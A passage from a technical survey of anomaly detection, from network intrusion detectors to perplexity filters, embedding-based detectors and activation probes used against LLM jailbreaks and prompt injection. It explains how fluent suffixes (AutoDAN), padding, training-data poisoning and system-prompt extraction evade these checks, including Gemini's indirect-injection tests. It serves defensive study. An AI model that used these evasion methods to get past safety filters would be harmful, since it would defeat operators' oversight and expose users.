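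An attacker could go further and put just one instruction in each packet. Anagram could detect this only with a threshold close to zero, and Wang and colleagues estimated that 10% to 25% of all packets would then raise alarms. They proposed sending suspicious packets to a separate, heavily monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them. If the copy takes 20% longer to respond and receives a tenth of the requests, the average response time rises by only 2%. A high false-positive rate is much easier to tolerate in this design, because legitimate users still receive their answers.

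Anagram can also divide each packet into two parts with a secret random mask. The mask assigns runs of at least ten bytes to one part or the other, which keeps most of the short sequences intact. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. For example, if 100 of a packet's 1,000 sequences are new, its ordinary score is 0.10. If the mask puts 70 of the new sequences into a part with 400 sequences in total, that part scores 0.175. An attacker who doesn't know the mask cannot tell how much padding each part needs.

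Apart from sequences cut where the parts meet, the higher of the two scores is always at least as high as the score of the whole packet. This is also true of legitimate packets, so masking could easily have caused more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tried ten random masks for each sequence length and found that the false-positive rate remained comparable on average, although it varied more from mask to mask for short sequences. The experiment used the same worms as before and did not include an attacker who tried to evade an unknown mask. An attacker who could send many test packets and learn which ones raised alarms might gradually infer the mask.

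Anagram detected the modified blended attacks because their machine code contained unfamiliar sequences. In 2009, *English Shellcode*, by Joshua Mason and colleagues, challenged the assumption that such code has to look different from ordinary content. The paper describes a program that converts machine code into text resembling English prose, including the decoder. The program uses a statistical model of English to propose words, and selects text whose bytes also work as processor instructions.

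Mason and colleagues' attack matched the pattern of words and letters in English, so the attacker needed a collection of English text instead of a recording of the victim's traffic. Generating an attack usually took less than an hour on an ordinary computer, but the disguised code was much longer than the original, and a human reader would soon notice that the text made little sense. The code had to be disguised this way because a processor cannot follow instructions in English. An attacker who writes a prompt injection does not face this problem, since a language model can follow such instructions directly.

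### How few alarms are real

Attacks are rare, which is why only about one in 300 of the review summariser's rejections was a real attack. A detector with a lower false-positive rate has the same problem. Suppose again that one input in 10,000 is an attack, but that the detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 90. There are also 999,900 legitimate inputs, and 9,999 of them raise alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is:

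90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0089

Only about 0.9% of the alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise this to just under 1%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps far more. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 8% of alarms would be real, and with 0.01%, about 47%.

The same calculation shows why an operator may not notice successful evasion. If all the attackers learn to evade this detector, alarms per million inputs fall from 10,089 to 9,999, a drop of less than 1% that would be easy to miss among the daily variations in traffic.

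False alarms take more work to investigate when the investigator doesn't know what caused them. In *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks* (2006), Robertson, Vigna and colleagues noted that anomaly detectors were known for producing many false positives and giving little or no information about the type of attack.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which examined why operators so rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite extensive research. They argued, in part, that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at identifying meaningful novelty. Network traffic is also extremely varied, and an unusual packet may be harmless, so an operator told only that a packet is unusual still has to work out whether it is an attack.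 They added that errors do unusual harm in this field and that researchers lacked good public data for testing their systems.

They considered deliberate evasion less urgent than these problems because tailoring an attack to a particular detector takes time and skill. This was reasonable when most attacks came from worms that attacked every server the same way, but it is less so if an attacker can rewrite an attack with little effort.

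### Contaminating the training traffic

An attacker can also change what the detector classifies as normal by inserting chosen inputs into its training traffic. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues called attacks that influence the learning process causative and distinguished them from exploratory attacks, which leave the trained system unchanged. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguished training attacks from mimicry attacks.

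How much training data an attacker has to contribute depends on how the detector learns. Kruegel and Vigna's system sets its threshold above the highest score in training, so one extreme query among the first thousand can raise it. Anagram permanently treats a sequence as familiar after it occurs once in training. Wang and colleagues found that Anagram's false-positive rate eventually rose with more training, even though they had removed all known attacks from the traffic. They attributed this to its low tolerance of contaminated data.

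The review summariser's rules are less sensitive because each excludes the 50 most extreme of the 10,000 recorded reviews. Suppose a seller adds 60 reviews, each with a higher perplexity (less predictable wording) than any honest one. The perplexity limit still excludes about 50 reviews, but they are all the seller's, and the new limit admits the other ten. To raise the limit this far, the seller needs to contribute only slightly more than 0.5% of the record.

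This works if the developer learns from every submitted review. If only accepted reviews enter the record, the seller has to move the limits in small steps. Barreno and colleagues analysed this situation for a simple detector that accepts everything within a distance R of the average of its training data. Suppose it has already learned from n inputs and recalculates the average after each new one. The attacker repeatedly submits an input at the edge of the accepted region, in the same direction each time. When there are k inputs in the record, the next one moves the average by R/(k + 1). As the record grows from n to m inputs, these steps add up to about R ln(m/n). To move the average by a distance D, the attacker therefore needs a record of this size:

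m ≈ n · e^(D/R)

If the average starts from 10,000 honest inputs, an attacker needs about 17,000 hostile inputs to move it by R and about 191,000 to move it by 3R. Honest inputs that arrive in the meantime would pull the average back and slow the attack further.

A detector that gradually reduces the weight of old inputs loses most of this protection. If each new input always has a weight of 1/10,000, every hostile input moves the average by R/10,000, and 30,000 of them move it by 3R. But a detector often has to discount old inputs because legitimate traffic changes. PAYL has an option to do this, which would have helped it adjust to the PDF uploads at Columbia.

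Attackers can also contaminate training data to make a filter reject too much. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learned from its users' mail. The attacker sent spam containing many ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless, and a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may turn it off.

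Defenders tried to remove contaminated inputs before training. Wang and Stolfo proposed applying PAYL to its own training data, discarding the outliers and retraining it. This assumes that attacks are a small minority of the data and differ from the rest, so it misses an attack that already resembles normal traffic. Anagram discards training packets in which more than 5% of the sequences match known attacks, but a new attack may contain none of these sequences. Wang and colleagues also suggested learning only from requests to which the monitored copy of the server responds normally, but noted that an attacker could hide hostile content in a submitted form that the server would process without error.

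Training traffic must be plentiful as well as clean. In *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data*, Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) stressed that detection depends on both the quality and the completeness of the training data. People use some parts of a web application far less than others, so the traffic may contain few examples of normal use there. The same number of inputs from an attacker would then make up a larger share of the training data for those parts.

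Training data can also be contaminated without an attacker. *X-WAD* (August 2026) applies language models trained on normal traffic to web requests. It scores each token by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and highlights the unexpected parts of a request. This exposed inconsistent labels in a popular public dataset. Some attacks in the training data had been labelled as normal traffic, and detectors trained on it missed similar attacks, much as if someone had planted a backdoor. Highlighting can help a person find such errors if the mislabelled requests contain unexpected text, but it is less likely to reveal an injection in fluent, ordinary English.

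## Perplexity limits on prompts and the fluent attacks that passed them, 2023 to 2025

Any language model can supply surprisal scores like those X-WAD assigns to web requests. In 2023, researchers began averaging these scores over whole prompts to detect a new kind of jailbreak, produced by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). This algorithm, published by Andy Zou and colleagues, appends a short string of tokens to a request the model would refuse, then repeatedly changes the string to make the model more likely to comply. GCG's objective does not favour readable text, so its suffixes looked like random fragments of words, code and punctuation. An operator could therefore detect them by measuring how predictable ordinary prompts were and rejecting prompts that were much less predictable.

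### From surprisal to a limit

With natural logarithms, the unit of surprisal is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

To set a limit, the developer computes the perplexity of every prompt in the benign record and picks a value that only a chosen share of them exceed, 0.5% for the review summariser. The limit is valid only for perplexities computed with the same model, because another model would score the same prompts differently.

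An average can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose the summariser's limit is 40, and an attacker adds 20 odd tokens, averaging 7.0 nats, to a review of 180 ordinary tokens averaging 3.0. The average surprisal is:

(180 × 3.0 + 20 × 7.0) / 200 = 3.4 nats

The review's perplexity is e^3.4, or about 30, so it passes. Even 97 ordinary tokens would have diluted the odd ones enough for it to pass. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a real jailbreak that combines a suffix of about 25 tokens with a template of about 500, so the suffix has little effect on the average.

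A windowed limit divides the text into short stretches and tests the one with the highest perplexity. A window containing only the 20 unusual tokens has a perplexity of e^7.0, or about 1,100, however much ordinary text surrounds it. But perplexity also varies more between short windows of legitimate text. In a window of ten tokens, one rare product code with a surprisal of 12 nats raises the perplexity from 20 to 49 if the other nine tokens average 3.0 nats. Longer texts also have more windows that could exceed the limit. If each window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a review with 20 windows has a 2% chance of rejection. The developer therefore has to calibrate this limit separately, using the highest-scoring window of each benign prompt.

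*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens, but this finer measurement does not help if the attack contains no unusual tokens. A fluent instruction that averages 3.2 nats per token throughout has a perplexity of about 25, so it passes a limit of 40 on the whole text and on each window.

### Early success against random-looking suffixes

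For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. After the researchers excluded prompts that still ended in the algorithm's placeholder text, all the rest scored above 200. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high-scoring ordinary prompts included single words and short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

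*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how much one typing error can raise perplexity. GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, and misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas had found that the best single limit for their data was about 1,000, which would reject the misspelled sentence.

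To reduce such errors, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length. GCG attacks are fairly long because they append a suffix to a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. On test data, the classifier detected 355 of 359 GCG attacks. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text. The training data also included attacks, so the results don't show how well a limit learned from benign traffic alone would work.

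In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity limits, one on the whole text and one on windows of ten tokens. On five models, no more than 1% of GCG attacks passed the whole-text limit, and none passed the windowed one.

Jain and colleagues set each limit at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests written in plain English, rather than calibrating it on benign traffic. This meant that only the added suffix could trigger the filter. On ordinary instructions from another dataset, the whole-text limit rejected an average of 6.3% and the windowed limit 8.9%. The windowed limit's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. They considered it untenable to drop one benign query in ten.

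Researchers still calibrate limits this way. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) sets a GPT-2 limit at the highest perplexity among the original harmful requests, to avoid any false positives on natural requests. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that such a limit may reject many ordinary prompts, which vary far more than a list of short English requests.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, who knew about the filter and added perplexity to GCG's objective. With a small weight on perplexity, the attacks nearly always passed the whole-text limit, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes no longer worked as jailbreaks. In a separate comparison at the small weight, 10-token suffixes had an average success rate of 52%, compared with 32% for 20-token suffixes, and passed the windowed limit nearly twice as often. Jain and colleagues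 concluded that evading a perplexity limit could be hard even for an attacker who knew everything about it, but left open whether better optimisers would change this.

### Injections that were readable from the start

People who write injections by hand never had this difficulty, because they can give the model its instructions in ordinary sentences.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, measured how often perplexity limits miss such text. They noted that earlier work had no principled way to choose the limit. For each application task, they set theirs so that at most 1% of 100 clean texts exceeded it. GPT-4's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed, so they computed perplexity with the open model Llama-2-13b-chat. The attack combined several hand-written ways to make the model treat its original task as finished,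 followed by an instruction for another task.

| Application's task | Attacks missed by the whole-text limit | Attacks missed by the windowed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 77% | 40% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 83% | 57% |
| Summarisation | 97% | 75% |
| Sentiment analysis | 100% | 94% |
| Grammar correction | 100% | 99% |
| Detecting hateful posts | 100% | 99% |
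| Detecting spam messages | 100% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the good quality of the injected text. Differences in the clean texts probably explain why the results varied between tasks. Text messages, social media posts and sentences full of grammatical mistakes are hard to predict, so the limit has to be high to let them through. The limits worked best on pairs of carefully written sentences. An operator whose users write informally would therefore get the least protection.

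The benchmark also shows how calibrating on a small sample can raise the false-positive rate. With 100 clean texts, the lowest limit that excludes no more than 1% is the second-highest perplexity in the sample. A new clean text ranked among these 100 is equally likely to take any of 101 places, two of which are above the limit. The expected false-positive rate is therefore 2/101, or about 2%, double the intended rate. In the tests, the windowed limits rejected 2% of new clean texts on average, and 4% for duplicate sentences. The review summariser's developer can avoid most of this error by using a larger sample. With 10,000 reviews and 50 exclusions, the expected rate is 51/10,001, or 0.51%, against an intended 0.5%.

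In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul obtained a similar result with GPT-2 and another collection of injections. The perplexity distributions of benign prompts and attacks were nearly inseparable. They used only one dataset and suspected that its attacks lacked variety, but more varied attacks would make little difference if they were also in ordinary English.

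### Adding fluency to the objective

Automated attacks soon became readable too. Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack had trouble partly because GCG can change any token in a fixed-length suffix. Replacing an early word can turn the rest of a sentence into nonsense, so few replacements make the suffix both more effective and more fluent.

A month later, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack that writes its suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does. It chooses each token by adding two scores. The first measures how likely the model is to give the answer the attacker wants once the token is added. The second is the token's log-probability given the preceding text. This is its surprisal with the sign reversed, so raising this score directly lowers the quantity the filter measures.

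Adding the scores works well because the number of words that would sound natural next varies from place to place in a sentence. After "the kettle", many words would sound natural and have similar log-probabilities, so the attack can choose among them by how well they serve the attacker's aim. After "in spite", nearly every word except "of" has a very low log-probability, so the choice depends on fluency.

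Zhu and colleagues tested AutoDAN against a filter that rejected prompts with a perplexity above 884, a limit they calibrated on more than 20,000 real user prompts, 10% of which exceeded it. On Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot model, the filter reduced GCG's success rate on new requests from 96% to 0%, and reduced the rate for the version of GCG with a perplexity term from 87% to 21%. AutoDAN's success rate was 88% with or without the filter. Its suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for the user prompts. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to reject over 90% of normal prompts.

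Text with a perplexity of 12 is also unusual, so an operator could add a lower limit to reject text that is too predictable. But an attacker who can write text at 12 could probably reach 100 by choosing slightly less predictable words, and would then have more freedom to pursue the attack's aim. The lower limit would also reject legitimate stock phrases and copied text.

AutoDAN was mainly a jailbreak method, but Zhu and colleagues also used it for direct prompt injection, to make models reveal an application's confidential instructions. It succeeded in 95.6% of tests on Vicuna-7B, compared with 2% for simply asking for the instructions.

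Later attacks also produced fluent text. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its suffixes, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. Perplexity limits stopped most GCG attacks but missed these suffixes, whose scores overlapped with those of benign instructions. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined the BEAST attack on 21 examples from two tasks. The attack raised average perplexity in only nine examples and maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that any single limit would have produced many errors.

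The attacker doesn't need to know which model the filter uses and can measure fluency with any model trained on similar text, because such models give broadly similar scores for how ordinary a piece of English is. *GASP* (2024) presents another attack with fluent suffixes, and several models gave those suffixes consistently low perplexity.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that perplexity had in effect become a constraint attacks must satisfy. But researchers can't compare their results if they measure perplexity with different language models. The paper proposes computing it from short sequences of tokens, which is closer to how Anagram examined network packets. This measure would serve as a common test for attacks on different models.

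### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of eight defences against indirect injections, including a perplexity limit. The testers hid malicious text in material that Gemini 2.0 retrieved for its user. The text was meant to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker through a calendar event.

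The researchers used three automated attacks: Beam Search, which adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, and Actor Critic and TAP, which produce natural language. With the perplexity limit set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers had optimised the attacks against a model with no defences and did not adapt them to the filter. Like hand-written injections, the natural-language attacks were already fluent, so they needed no separate fluency term.

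The limit was much better at detecting Beam Search. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 75% of these attacks without rejecting any benign emails. Of the window sizes Shi and colleagues tried, 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% of the attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They warn that no single limit or window size may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

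Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with safe responses. Without an external filter, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero in the calendar scenario, and from 74.8% to 4.2% in a similar scenario with email. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in the email one. The training had stopped most of the attacks that a perplexity limit could catch, so adding a limit would make less difference than on Gemini 2.0.

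### Padding phishing emails with harmless text

Attackers can also add harmless text without knowing exactly what a detector measures. In May 2026, Luke Wescott and Anna Bertiger of the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails that contained long passages of hidden text. IT Brew, a technology news outlet, reported that one email included an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel, in type too small for a person to see. The senders apparently hoped that an AI-based filter would read the hidden text and judge the email harmless. Spammers used ordinary words the same way in the good-word attacks of the 2000s.

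Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen a few dozen cases in a week. But he said, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a situation in which it would. The number of cases is little evidence of whether the tactic works, because copying a novel into an email takes the sender almost no effort.

The emails targeted AI-based filters in general, and Sublime did not identify perplexity as their target. Padding would reduce a whole-text perplexity score, as it did for the 20 odd tokens in the review, but it would hardly affect a windowed score, because adding ordinary windows does not lower the perplexity of the worst one. A phishing message in fluent English would pass both tests without padding, so the padding matters mainly to filters that judge the overall content of an email. An email filter could compare the visible text with the hidden text and treat a hidden novel as suspicious,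 whatever its perplexity.

### What a perplexity limit still stops

A reason to keep a perplexity limit is that it removes attacks like GCG, whose code anyone can download and run, with little computation. Shi and colleagues point out that a well-designed implementation may need no extra computation, because the language model already calculates the necessary probabilities while processing the prompt. An operator who uses somebody else's model may not have access to those probabilities, but can calculate perplexity with a small model such as GPT-2.

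Jain and colleagues suggest using the perplexity limit to choose which prompts need further checks, or to help identify malicious users, instead of discarding every prompt above it. For example, another model could paraphrase a suspicious prompt, which would probably destroy a random-looking suffix but preserve the meaning of a legitimate question. A user flagged by mistake would then get a delayed or slightly worse answer. Alon and Kamfonas also wanted to detect malicious users, even when their attacks failed.

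Jain and colleagues also argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. The GCG attacks they studied already required 513,000 model evaluations. But a perplexity limit does not cause that increase for attackers who can use natural language. In Google DeepMind's tests without defences, TAP usually needed fewer queries than Beam Search, and creating a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

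Other defenses can stop some of the fluent attacks that pass a perplexity limit. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports that a safety classifier applied to the model's responses reduced the success rate of the paper's fluent suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%. Such a classifier is designed to detect harmful content, so it would be unlikely to flag a summary of kettle reviews that omits the leak.

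## Detectors trained only on benign prompts, 2024 to 2026

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, whatever its topic. A filter can use embeddings to compare texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The numbers can serve as coordinates that place each text at a point, so two complaints about leaking kettles lie close together and a question about tax law lies far from both. The review summariser's distance rule compares texts this way.

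As a language model processes a text, each of its layers also produces long lists of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose its next token, so they may contain information that an embedding lacks, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. An operator can read activations only with access to the model's internals.

To fit a benign-only detector, a developer converts recorded benign inputs into points and summarises where those points lie. The detector then rejects any new input whose point is too far from them.

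### Measuring distance from ordinary prompts

Hardly any text lies near the average point, the simplest summary of benign traffic, because embeddings have so many dimensions. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 embeddings of ordinary instructions, each with 1,024 numbers, and found that 90% lay in a hollow shell around the average. When they added 2,000 toxic texts, distance from the average separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.733. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

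On the same texts, the full Mahalanobis distance, which PAYL had simplified by treating measurements as independent, reached 0.944. For example, two measurements might each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation with each other of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A text that is 1 above average on both is at an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the average, and so is a text that is 1 above on one and 1 below on the other. The Mahalanobis distance is √(2/1.9) ≈ 1.03 for the first text and √(2/0.1) ≈ 4.47 for the second, because the second combination is rare among safe texts.

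T3, a detector by Ganguly and colleagues, compares a new prompt with the safe examples near it instead of with one overall average. It uses three embedding models separately and scales every embedding to length 1, so only its direction matters. It draws a sphere around each text, just large enough to contain the text's k nearest neighbours. It then computes four measures of how a new prompt overlaps with the m safe examples.

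| Measure | Value for a new prompt | Neighbours that set the sphere's size |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in any safe example's sphere, otherwise 0 | other safe examples |
| Density | number of safe examples' spheres that contain the prompt, divided by km | other safe examples |
| Recall | share of safe examples that lie in the prompt's own sphere | other prompts under test |
| Coverage | 1 if any safe example lies in the prompt's own sphere, otherwise 0 | other prompts under test |

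If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the safe examples, it is equally likely to have any rank from first to m-th among the nearest neighbours of a given safe example. It is therefore among the k nearest with probability k/m, and on average it lies in k of the m spheres. With k set to 5, a new kettle review would lie in five spheres on average, while a question about tax law might lie in none.

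T3 computes four measures with each of three embedding models, giving 12 numbers per prompt. It then fits one of two standard models to the numbers from the safe examples. A Gaussian mixture describes them as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives unusual prompts a low probability. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the safe examples and treats anything outside as suspicious. Both produce an anomaly score, and the operator rejects prompts that score above a threshold.

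Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are tested at the same time. In a benchmark, an attack is usually near many similar attacks, so its sphere is small and contains few safe examples. A single attack among ordinary prompts would have a larger sphere and might look more normal. The benchmarks may therefore overstate how well T3 detects isolated attacks.

### Unfamiliar text and harmful text

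Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and tested it on 18 benchmarks. They report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts. An operator who has only benign traffic can't find this threshold, because it depends on how the harmful texts score. These are some of the results for the version with a support vector machine:

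| Benchmark | Harmful texts | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | offensive social media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | harmful requests | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | harmful requests | 0.608 | 87.6% |

On OffensEval, T3 did far better than the existing safety filters. The best of those, Google's Perspective API, rejected 51.7% of safe prompts. But to catch 95% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, T3 would have had to reject nearly 90% of safe prompts. The version with a Gaussian mixture did slightly better, at 78.5%.

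The sources of the texts probably explain much of this difference. The safe texts in these tests came from the instruction collections, while the OffensEval texts came from social media, so T3 could separate them partly by recognising social media posts. A polite post might have scored as high as an offensive one. The tests in other languages have the same weakness. T3's AUROC hardly varied across more than 14 languages, but its safe examples were in English, so the tests don't show that it would accept a harmless question in German.

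T3 failed when Ganguly and colleagues took the safe and harmful texts from a single source, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. The two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, and their embeddings were almost the same. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the preferred responses, which contain so much profanity that harmful text is typical of the supposedly safe data. They conclude that T3 needs carefully selected safe examples. An operator who only records traffic may not have such examples.

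T3 was better at detecting HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. Its AUROC was 0.98, and it wrongly flagged 4.4% of benign prompts when set to catch 95% of attacks, so fluent rewording does not always evade detection. But nobody had adapted HILL's questions to evade T3, and the main evaluation included no adaptive attacker.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit a model. AutoDAN's readable suffixes had already cast doubt on this, and the theory behind T3 does not require it. Even with unlimited safe examples, T3's precision measure detects only the harmful texts that lie outside the region safe texts occupy. The other measures can reveal that harmful texts concentrate in different parts of that region than safe texts do. This helps against harmful texts as a group, but an attacker needs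 only one text in a part where safe texts are common.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues tested their detector more fairly in one respect. They included the safe portions of their benchmarks among the safe examples, so a text's source revealed less about whether it was harmful. The detector reads the model's activations at the last token of the model's own response, so it is not an input filter. The model has to answer before the operator can withhold the answer.

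Chen and colleagues first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a much longer list of mostly zeros. For some of their models, it turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384, of which about 100 are active for any one text. The simpler version of the detector groups the safe examples into clusters and selects the entries that are active most often. It then uses only those entries to score a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. The detector can ignore most of the list because similar texts tend to activate the same entries. A more complex version learns a separate selection for each cluster and measures how accurately it can reconstruct the original activations.

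Averaged over the five larger models in the study, the simpler version had an AUROC of 0.904 and the elaborate one 0.909. Mahalanobis distance on the unconverted activations reached 0.893, and a Gaussian mixture 0.903, so the new methods were only slightly better than much older ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled safe and unsafe examples. On LLaMA3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.972, not much higher than the simpler detector's 0.937. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught 90.5% of unsafe cases and the detector only 45.7%. AUROC covers every threshold, including those that reject far too much legitimate text, so two classifiers with similar AUROCs can differ greatly at the thresholds an operator would use.

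The detector also confused unfamiliar text with unsafe text. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the training data, the simpler version's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so safe texts tended to look more suspicious than unsafe ones. They largely corrected this by adjusting each cluster's scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.962. But the adjusted detector no longer relies only on benign data, since the adjustment uses unsafe examples. The harmless examples used for the adjustment also came from the same two collections as the test examples, so a third kind of harmless text might cause the same problem.

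### The guarantee for benign inputs

Developers can use a record of benign inputs to limit how often a detector rejects legitimate ones, whatever the detector measures. The only assumption is that past and future benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The next benign input is then statistically no different from the recorded ones.

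Suppose a filter records n benign values of some measurement and accepts anything between the smallest and the largest. Together with the next benign value there are n + 1 values. If no two are equal, each has the same chance of being the smallest, 1/(n + 1), and the same chance of being the largest. The filter rejects the new value only if it is one or the other, so:

P(rejection) = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) = 2/(n + 1)

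With 10,000 reviews on record, a range rejects a new legitimate review with a probability of at most 2/10,001, or about 0.02%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the filter accepts a value equal to the smallest or largest recorded. Six ranges together reject the review with a probability of at most 0.12%, even if no two reject the same review.

Unlike a limit based on a bell curve, this one holds for any shape of distribution. But it is an average over all the records the developer might have collected, and the rate for a particular record can be higher. With 100 independent values, the average rate is just under 2%, but about one record in 27 would produce a range that rejects more than 5% of new values. The assumption also fails when legitimate traffic changes, as it did at Columbia when students started uploading PDFs.

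Conformal novelty detection applies the same reasoning to anomaly scores. In its simplest form, the developer divides the benign examples into two parts, fits a detector to one part, and uses it to score the other. The p-value of a new input is the probability that a benign input would look at least as unusual:

p = (1 + number of the n calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

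If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A filter that rejects inputs with p at or below 0.01 has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. A poor detector catches fewer attacks but does not raise that limit.

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are benign. This is closer to what an operator who investigates alarms wants to know, but limiting it requires stronger evidence when attacks are rare. To flag one prompt in 100 while keeping the rate at 10%, the standard procedure requires a p-value of 0.1/100, or 0.001. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 999 examples. To flag one prompt in 10,000, the developer needs at least 99,999.

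Dividing the benign examples therefore leaves fewer for both fitting and calibration. If a developer has 2,000 and uses 1,500 to fit the detector, only 500 remain for calibration, and no p-value can be lower than 1/501. Lee and colleagues use all the examples for both purposes. For each new input, they calculate an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the input is benign. A benign input therefore has at most a 5% chance of receiving an e-value of 20 or more.

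Lee and colleagues tested the method on prompts that Ayub and Majumdar had collected to train a supervised classifier. Each of 1,000 trials used 2,000 benign prompts as the record of benign traffic, then tested 80 other benign prompts and 20 malicious ones. The method combined Isolation Forests with three kinds of embeddings and chose the most promising combinations for each prompt. It generally found more of the malicious prompts than the methods that divide the benign examples, even when those methods used the combination that proved best in hindsight. But malicious prompts made up a fifth of each test, far more than in most real traffic, and they were a random sample from a fixed collection.

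The guarantee assumes that a new prompt's value is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded values, but an attacker can choose the rank. If recorded perplexities range from 8 to 300, the attacker can aim for 60. Meeting a 2% limit on false positives also doesn't show that a filter stops many attacks, because a filter that rejected 2% of inputs at random would meet the limit and stop only 2% of attacks.

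The guarantee also helps an attacker whose values follow the same distribution as benign ones, because the filter rejects both equally rarely. A range learned from 10,000 reviews would stop such an attacker at most about once in 5,000 attempts. A larger record would make rejections rarer still, because every new extreme value widens the range.

### Looking for signs of a suppressed refusal

A detector may be harder to evade if it measures something the attack has to change. For a jailbreak, this could be the model's tendency to refuse. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests two detectors that look for such changes in the model's activations. Both learn from harmful and harmless prompts, so neither is benign-only.

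The older detector, JBShield, computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers had reported that their own adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. But an attacker has to lower only one of the scores to evade it, whereas a text must satisfy every rule before the review summariser accepts it.

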